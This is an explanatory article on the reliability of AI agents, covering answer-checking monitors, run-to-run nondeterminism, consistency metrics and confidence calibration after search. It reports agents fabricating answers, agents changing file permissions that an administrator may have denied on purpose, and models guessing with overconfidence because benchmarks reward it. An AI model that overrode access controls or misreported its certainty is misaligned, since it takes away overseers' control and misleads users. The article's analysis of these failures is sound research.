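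Checks on the finished answer can catch some errors the model misses. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that tests whether the values in an answer appear in any tool output and recalculates sums from the retrieved rows. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also checks the agent's steps after an error and whether the answer addresses the question. If the monitor finds a problem, the agent can revise its answer. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version that only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

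The monitor also helped least with truncated data, lowering fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 total passes the check because it is the correct sum of the rows the tool returned. The stronger model usually didn't intervene either, since it starts monitoring only after an error appears. Catching this failure would require information from outside the payload, such as the number of rows the table should have.

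Letting agents fix the fault themselves helped the more capable of the two models the researchers highlight far more than the other. When agents could change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. In a real company, an administrator may have denied that access on purpose, and an agent that changed the permissions to finish its task would cause a more serious problem than an unanswered question.

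## Why does the same request give different results on different runs?

The failure rates given so far are averages over many requests, so they don't show whether a system fails on the same requests every time or on different ones. If the failures vary between runs, passing a test once is only weak evidence that the system will pass it again.

Nondeterminism, or getting different outputs from the same input, has several sources. The model may pick its tokens at random, and the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. A search may break ties differently, the data behind a tool may change between runs, and a tool may respond late.

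### Random sampling

A model gives every possible next token a logit, z, and turns the logits into probabilities with

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model has written "The notice period is", and only two tokens are plausible, "thirty" with a logit of 2 and "ninety" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "ninety" in 27% of runs. At 0.2, it does so in 0.7%. At zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest logit.

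Developers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that every run makes the same draws. Fixing the seed does not prevent differences in the arithmetic between runs (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Some models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, sent OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5, which this model family does not support. The service returned a normal answer and no error. A developer who sets the temperature to zero may therefore believe that sampling is off when it isn't.

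### Rounding errors and busy servers

Even when the temperature setting works, setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

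- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding 4 again gives 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the usual explanation for varying outputs is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once, and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

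A server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together, and the number of requests in the batch changes between runs. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. As a result, one user's answer depends on how busy the service is, even though no text passes between requests.

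The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they gave Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but whichever one the model writes becomes part of the input for everything after it.

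The lab's repair makes the computation batch-invariant, so the result for one request no longer depends on the batch size. Three operations in the model add up long lists of numbers (a normalisation step, matrix multiplication and attention), and the lab fixed the order of addition in each. For example, ordinary attention software may divide 1,000 stored entries into four parts of 250 to keep the cores busy, and into a different number of parts when the load changes. The repaired version always uses parts of 256 entries, which gives three full parts and one of 232. After the repair, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

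The repair slows the model down. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repaired version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work in SGLang, an open program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, an alternative that generates text in the ordinary way, verifies it and goes back when the check fails. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable output. Both fixes must run on the server, so users of a hosted model depend on the provider to offer them.

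### How one token changes a whole answer

Most rounding errors are too small to change which token the model chooses. If the choice is between two tokens and one has probability p, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ when the tokens are tied but only about 0.01δ when one has a probability of 99%. A rounding error can therefore change the choice only when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

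In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running the same questions 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen questions. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. Larger batches increased the variation.

The longer an output is, the more chances small differences have to change it. If, for example, every token had a 0.1% chance of differing from a reference run, an output of n tokens would match the reference with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 tokens and 14% for 2,000.

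The risk varies from token to token. In the Feynman test, it was zero for 102 tokens and 0.8% at the next one. Longer outputs still contain more points where the top candidate tokens are almost equally likely, and models that reason before answering produce long outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version altered outputs even without random sampling. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference at an early token can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

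### Ties, changing collections and late replies

If the model's input has room for eight passages and two are tied for eighth place, the model receives whichever one the software happens to list first. A rule for breaking ties makes the same search on the same collection always give the same list. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a study of financial tasks at IBM, sorted passages by score, then by the importance of the section they came from, then by identification number.

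Results can also change because the collection has changed. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang et al., 2025) found that common search methods can repeat their results exactly on fixed data, but that adding about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 changed roughly 20% of the top 50 results. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so they would be expected to take about a fifth of the places, and the old documents that stayed in the top 50 kept their order exactly. The change is therefore probably not a sign of instability. Users often want such changes. Once someone indexes the 2024 amendment, for example, the answer about the notice period should change from ninety days to thirty.

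Some search systems return different sources for the same query even within minutes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, sent each query three times in a row. In large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs used exactly the same sources, and most of the others used substantially different ones. When the sources were the same, the answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of pairs, so the audit attributes essentially all the variation to the search.

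That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The audit compared answers by their embeddings, which barely distinguish "30 days" from "60 days", so some contradictions could count as near-identical answers.

A tool can also change its reply for reasons unrelated to the model, like the commercial service that returned one record fewer when sent the same query again. Results can also vary with timing, because a slow reply may arrive in time on one run and time out on the next. If an agent sends two calls at once and the harness adds the replies in order of arrival, the model may read them in either order, and some models give more weight to whatever comes last. Khatchadourian and Franco added random delays of up to 100 milliseconds to their tools and found that scheduling had no effect on consistency at temperature zero, but delays that short would rarely cause a timeout.

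### The chance of succeeding every time

An agent that handles a refund correctly 90% of the time sounds reliable, but a company with eight refund requests a day needs all eight to go right. A customer-service benchmark called τ-bench introduced a measure for this, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

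pass^k = pᵏ

For the refund agent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Many benchmarks instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the same agent and eight attempts, that is almost exactly 100%. Pass@k is useful when someone can check all the attempts and pick one that works, as with code that has tests, but not for a customer who gets only one attempt.

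The formula applies to one task at a time. Across many tasks, systems with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose two systems each succeed in 60% of runs. One always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest, so its average pass^10 is 60%. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so its pass^10 is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Running each system once on every task would give them about the same score. Researchers at Princeton therefore score agents on consistency as well as accuracy.

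One can estimate pass^k from repeated runs by calculating the fraction of groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, there are 120 possible groups of three runs, and 84 of them contain no failure. The estimate for pass^3 is then 84/120, or 70%.

### Do larger models vary more?

Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that smaller models suit regulated finance better because they give exactly the same output when a request is repeated. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports from retrieved passages, writing SQL database queries, and writing short summaries for clients. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched.

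| Identical outputs at temperature zero | Questions on reports | SQL | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Granite-3-8B | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Mistral Medium | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B is too far from 100% to be chance. But 16 runs can't show that the small models are perfectly repeatable, since the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 16 goes down to 80.6%. They also can't show that Llama-3.3-70B is less consistent than the small models, because a difference as large as that between 12 out of 16 and 16 out of 16 would appear about one time in ten if two models were equally consistent.

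The bigger problem is that the conclusion about size rests on five models from five developers, and more runs wouldn't solve it. The steepest drop comes from a single model, and GPT-OSS-120B differs from the others in several ways.

The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so even a one-line database query comes at the end of a much longer output. It is large in total parameters, but it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, fewer than either of the small models, which use all of theirs.

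Another difference is that Qwen2.5-7B ran on a local machine, while the other four models ran on IBM's hosted service. Shah (2026) observed in *Causal Agent Replay* that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, while hosted models vary. Hosting can't be the whole explanation, because Granite was also hosted and still matched in every run.

A second IBM study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite pattern, with larger models giving more consistent answers. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions ten times with random sampling, and a question counted as consistent if the model gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 98%. At a temperature of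 1.0, they were consistent on 50% and 94%. The other two models in the group with 50 to 80 billion parameters reached 96% and 99% at 0.3.

Llama-3.3-70B thus looks unsteady in one study and very steady in the other, probably because the tasks differ. In the multiple-choice test, the answer is one letter. On questions it can answer correctly, a larger model gives that letter nearly all the probability, so random sampling rarely changes the answer. In the study of financial tasks, the answer is a passage of text, and a single changed word counts as a mismatch.

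Model size doesn't seem to affect the rounding errors themselves. Fu and colleagues compared four Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that token probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four. They suggest that models differ in repeatability because of how often their most likely next tokens are nearly tied and how long their outputs are. However, the test used one GPU, and a very large model needs several, which may add more variation.

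### Same decision, different steps

In an agent, a change in one step alters the input for the next. To isolate the model's contribution to this variation, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

Across runs, the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The values they passed to those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered the similarity of the values to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear requests.

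Smaller models were about as consistent as larger ones. For the order of tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.91, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.87. These differences are well within the margin of error.

When two runs differed, they first diverged within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan recommends monitoring those steps, but even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, which makes the figure less surprising. Groups of runs that called tools in a stable order were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for less stable groups. Part of that gap may reflect the tasks, since easy, clear requests make both a stable order and a correct result more likely.

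An agent can give the same final answer on every run but take different steps to reach it, which a comparison of the answers alone would miss. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of agents that handled invented compliance alerts and data errors. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, about a negative trade price, all three runs decided on "quarantine", but only one also called the tool that alerts a human.

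The 84% may be too high. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a reply, it recorded a default, which for data errors was "quarantine", and the logs don't show when this happened. Identical results also become less likely as the number of runs increases. An agent that chooses one option with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1 will make the same choice on every run in 73% of cases over three runs and in 43% over eight. The hosted models had three runs per case and the local ones eight, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

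The gap persists in newer models. For *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 similar cases and measured the share of runs that matched the most common result.

| Share of runs that agree | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools called, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, entered values and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

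With three runs, this measure can't fall below 33%, so the last row is close to the bottom of the scale. Some of the variation is harmless, such as a reworded explanation to a human reviewer, but some of it changes the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in every run, but because it worded one lookup differently, it found no history in one run and a record of 50 earlier cases in the other two. All three runs reached the same decision.

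### A company's search system over 7,390 runs

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a system at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. The system decides what to search for, how many searches to run and when to stop. The researchers asked it each of 739 questions ten times, keeping the model, tools, documents and settings fixed. For every question, they knew one page that contained the answer.

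The system found that page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, in only some runs for 18.5% (about 137 questions), and in none for 30.6%. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance on each independent run, more than 99% of them would have had mixed results. The system was therefore consistent on most questions, but a single test run would have counted each of the mixed ones as a success or a failure more or less by luck.

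Gupta and colleagues then compared the ten answers to each question in pairs, using a language model to judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. In about a quarter of the pairs (8,092), the answers differed in meaning. For each of these pairs, the researchers looked for the first step at which the two runs differed.

| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
| --- | --- |
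| Searches | 43.9% |
| Final text only | 18.0% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Nearly half of the differences in searches (20.1% of all differing pairs) began with the number of searches in the first round. For example, when asked about reporting features in one product, the system ran four searches at once in one run and three in another.

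The first difference between runs doesn't necessarily cause the different answers, and the shares depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose for counting two searches or pieces of reasoning as different. Still, the results suggest that answers might vary less if ordinary code set the number of searches instead of the model choosing it each time. Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

Letting the model control the search didn't help it find the right page. A simpler version that searched once and then answered found the right page in 61.8% of runs. The model that controlled its search gave answers that covered more of what users asked, but the documents supported 82.9% of its claims, compared with 95.7% for the simpler version.

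The most serious cases are among the pairs that differ only in the final text. In 185 of these, the two answers contradicted each other although the system had taken the same steps, so a log of the searches would not show the problem. For example, one run stated that users cannot reset a "production sandbox", and another stated that they can, with caution.

### Making runs comparable

To find out why an agent behaved differently between runs, a developer has to hold everything except the suspected cause constant. Software can record every tool output during one run and return the same outputs in the next, which rules out changes in the data, such as a new account balance. Shah does this for every input that can vary and treats the model as the only part that won't repeat exactly. The software then reports how often the model repeats the same action.

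A recording has no reply for a call that the agent didn't make the first time, and agents often word their calls differently. A developer has to decide in advance how to handle such calls, for example by stopping the run or by having the tool answer from a frozen copy of the database. A replay shows only how much the model varies on its own, whereas a live run shows what users will experience, including changes in the data.

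The records also have to be complete. In an experiment for DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs that had repeated perfectly. The shortened records still matched perfectly, so comparing them did not reveal the missing calls.

Researchers can't freeze the data when they test on live websites, so a task may become impossible when a site changes. In *PERSONATRAIL*, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) replay the recorded clicks before each round of testing. If the replay fails, a language model checks whether the task is still possible another way, and the researchers drop it if not.

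Because some variation remains, each request needs to be tested repeatedly, and detecting rare failures takes many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on a request less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. Ten runs per question, the number used at Adobe, are enough to find questions on which the system often changes its answer, but not those on which it fails once in a hundred times.

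Some differences between runs don't need fixing. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that a company should decide which properties of a result matter to the next step and check only those before accepting it. For example, two versions of a program can differ in every line and still pass the same tests. For irreversible actions, such as a payment, the check has to come before the tool call. The paper cites an experiment in which checking the agent's plan against fixed rules before any tool call made most setups fully repeatable, after other restrictions had given mixed results.

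### The same wrong answer every time

A system that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent. Fixed seeds, sorted passages and a batch-invariant server would not help the contract search if its index lacks the amendment. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that their test measures repeatability, not correctness, so the 16 matching outputs from the small models could all contain the same error.

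Models often repeat the same wrong answer across runs. In the multiple-choice test by Pinhanez and colleagues, at a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 18% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so on 33%.

Lowering the temperature makes agreement between runs a weaker sign that an answer is right, because it makes many uncertain answers repeatable without making them correct. At a temperature of 1.0, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B was consistent on 50% of the questions and right on 86% of those. At 0.3, it was consistent on 79% and right on 73% of those.

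## Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy once it has searched?

Agreement between runs is a clue to whether an answer is right, but most users see only one run and have to judge the answer by its wording. If the contract search returns "The notice period is ninety days" in the same tone whether or not it found the amendment, the wording doesn't help them. Replies after tool failures almost never included a warning.

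There are four places to look for a model's confidence:

- the internal probabilities that the model computes for the tokens of its answer;
- a percentage that the model writes when the prompt asks for one;
- phrases such as "probably" or "I believe";
- agreement between repeated answers to the same question.

A model's wording, the consistency of its repeated answers, and its internal probabilities often indicate different levels of confidence. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's PhD dissertation. Only the inconsistency between the answers indicated uncertainty. Internal probabilities are also affected by uncertainty about phrasing. A model may split probability between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace even when it has little uncertainty about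 the location. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

A model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates any other text, so the percentage need not match the model's internal probabilities. Stated percentages also tend to be round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models.

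### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

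ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − mean confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence from 0 to 1 and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

Researchers measure discrimination alone with the AUROC, which Advani applied to detectors of false success. For confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 again means chance. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the AUROC this way.

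Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong. System A states 80% confidence for five answers, of which four are right, and 60% for the other five, of which three are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 3. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. System B states 60% for all seven right answers and 40% for all three wrong ones.

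| Ten answers, seven right | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 1 |

B is much more useful than A, despite its very large calibration error. Checking B's three least confident answers finds every error, while checking A's five answers at 60% still misses one.

B is also easy to repair by replacing 60% with 100% and 40% with 0%, but no such replacement helps A. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that rescaling confidence without changing its order never changes the AUROC, because any cutoff on the new scale selects exactly the same answers as some cutoff on the old one.

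Temperature scaling, a common rescaling method, can't always fix even the calibration. It turns a confidence c into σ(logit(c)/T), where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), σ is the inverse of that function, and T is a positive constant. Dividing a positive logit by T leaves it positive, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. The smallest Gemma 3 model in Shen's study answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, and temperature scaling only reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit, reduced it to 0.030. But the AUROC was still 0.516, so the recalibrated model is roughly equivalent to one that states about 26% for nearly every answer.

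Stated percentages tend to be worse than other signals from the same models at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 for stated percentages and 0.63 to 0.75 for internal probabilities. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement between answers all had an ECE of about 0.04, so they would look equally good on that measure alone. But resolution, which measures how strongly accuracy varies with a signal, was more than twice as high for agreement as for stated confidence.

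### Searching and confidence in wrong answers

Search can make a model right more often and also more confident when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B in three settings: without a tool, with a tool explained only in a prompt, and with a tool after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good results. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for competition mathematics.

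| | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Search: Natural Questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| **Search: HotpotQA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| **Code: MATH-500** | | | |
| Accuracy | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |
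| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| **Code: AIME 2024** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

The confidence figures cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings. This keeps the questions the same across settings, which matters because the questions a better system still gets wrong are harder. But the figures exclude correct answers, so a model that became more confident about everything would look the same as one that became more confident only in its mistakes.

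Xuan and colleagues conclude that search makes calibration worse, but their figures show a clear deterioration only in the model's confidence in its remaining errors, which are the answers users most need a warning about. Without search, the model answered 15.5% of Natural Questions correctly. If its confidence in its other answers was similar to the 0.879 on the shared errors, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 72 points. After search training, the ECE was 0.528, so the overall gap probably shrank, because accuracy rose by much more than confidence did. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a nearly unchanged gap of 67 points before and 70 after.

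This reading also makes the study easier to reconcile with others. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested agents that forecast events, cites a 2025 study in which search improved calibration on general questions. In its own tests, search helped forecasts about the economy and sports, but it often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that code and search have opposite effects because they give different feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns passages, and these share words with the question even when they don't answer it. This explanation fits what happens when a search misses the evidence, but the experiment doesn't test it.

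On Natural Questions, about two thirds of the rise in confidence came with reinforcement learning and one third with the search tool. Training alone can't explain the rise, since the code agent's confidence in its errors fell after training. However, the researchers trained the two agents with different methods on different kinds of question, and this part of the study used a single small model. The code agent was also still far too confident, with an ECE of 0.692 on AIME 2024.

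A better search engine can reduce a model's expected calibration error (ECE) without making the model more cautious. The trained 3B model answered 34.8% of 1,000 short factual questions correctly when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an ECE of 0.610. With a live web search, it answered 76.2% correctly and the ECE was 0.213. These figures imply a mean confidence of roughly 96% in the first case and 97% in the second, so the ECE fell because accuracy rose.

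A model's stated confidence may also depend on when it gives it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen. *DualStake* (2026) asks a search agent for its confidence as a percentage after each search and again after the answer. Comparing the percentage after the last search with the one after the answer could separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of committing to an answer.

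### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know." On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds no clear answer.

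Accuracy alone can therefore rank a less reliable model first. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

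A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The break-even confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so guessing always raises the expected score.

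Suppose the contract search has a 60% chance of being right about the notice period. With a penalty of 1, the system should answer, since the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a penalty of 3, the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Choosing correctly requires a realistic estimate of that chance. If the system estimates 95% when the true chance is 60%, then with a penalty of 9, answering appears to earn 0.5 points on average but actually loses 3.

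Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, all four scored higher than when they weren't told. GPT-5's score, for instance, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models adjusted to the stakes, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

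The experiment shows which behaviour the scoring favours, not how developers train their models, so none of this proves that benchmark scores cause overconfidence. Training experiments give more direct evidence. Training a model to predict text tends to produce calibrated internal probabilities, because the model scores worse whenever its probabilities differ from how often each continuation occurs. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

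That later stage includes training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the training will favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. This is plausible, but the GPT-4 results don't isolate the effect, because they measure the probabilities of the letters A to D rather than the wording of answers, and they don't separate human preferences from the other rewards.

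### Training a model to state honest percentages

A developer can also include the stated percentage in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p, so honesty pays best. The honest reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 with a stated 60% and only 0.24 with a stated 95%.

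The test resembles a search that sometimes fails. Each HotpotQA question came with eight passages, and the researchers removed none, one or both of the two passages needed to answer it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 such examples. The last column gives the average ECE on six other question sets.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
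| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Training that rewarded only right answers reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. But the model's stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and calibration got worse on other questions. Including confidence in the reward improved both calibration and this distinction, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

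The internal probabilities of the model trained only on right answers still helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Their AUROC of 0.72 was the best in the experiment, but their ECE of 0.36 was as bad as that of the model's stated percentages.

Xuan and colleagues applied the same reward to agents that search for themselves. The 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Its ECE of 0.091 and AUROC of 0.941 look excellent, but a model can get such scores by giving many wrong answers with almost no confidence in them.

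The formula shows how this can happen. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. An honest attempt at a hard question with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1², or 0.01, so the model has almost no reason to try. Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

- 1 + a(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer;
- −bq² for a wrong answer.

Here a and b are positive constants. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, so the honest attempt earns at least 0.1 on average. The confidence that maximises the reward is ap / (ap + b(1 − p)), which equals p only if a and b are equal. If they differ, the reward would train the model to overstate or understate its chances.

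With this reward, the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5%. Its ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303, and its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. The 7B model's ECE fell from 0.363 to 0.238, and its AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.637. Even after these gains, confidence and accuracy differ by 24 to 30 points on average, which is still too much to take the stated percentages literally.

### What readers make of "probably"

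Few users ask for a percentage, so most judge a model's confidence by the wording of its answer. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score this wording in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They collected 10,000 sentences that express different degrees of doubt and had five people rate each one from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings and used it to score the answers of current models. The table shows results on SimpleQA, first with the plain question and then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain.

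| | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
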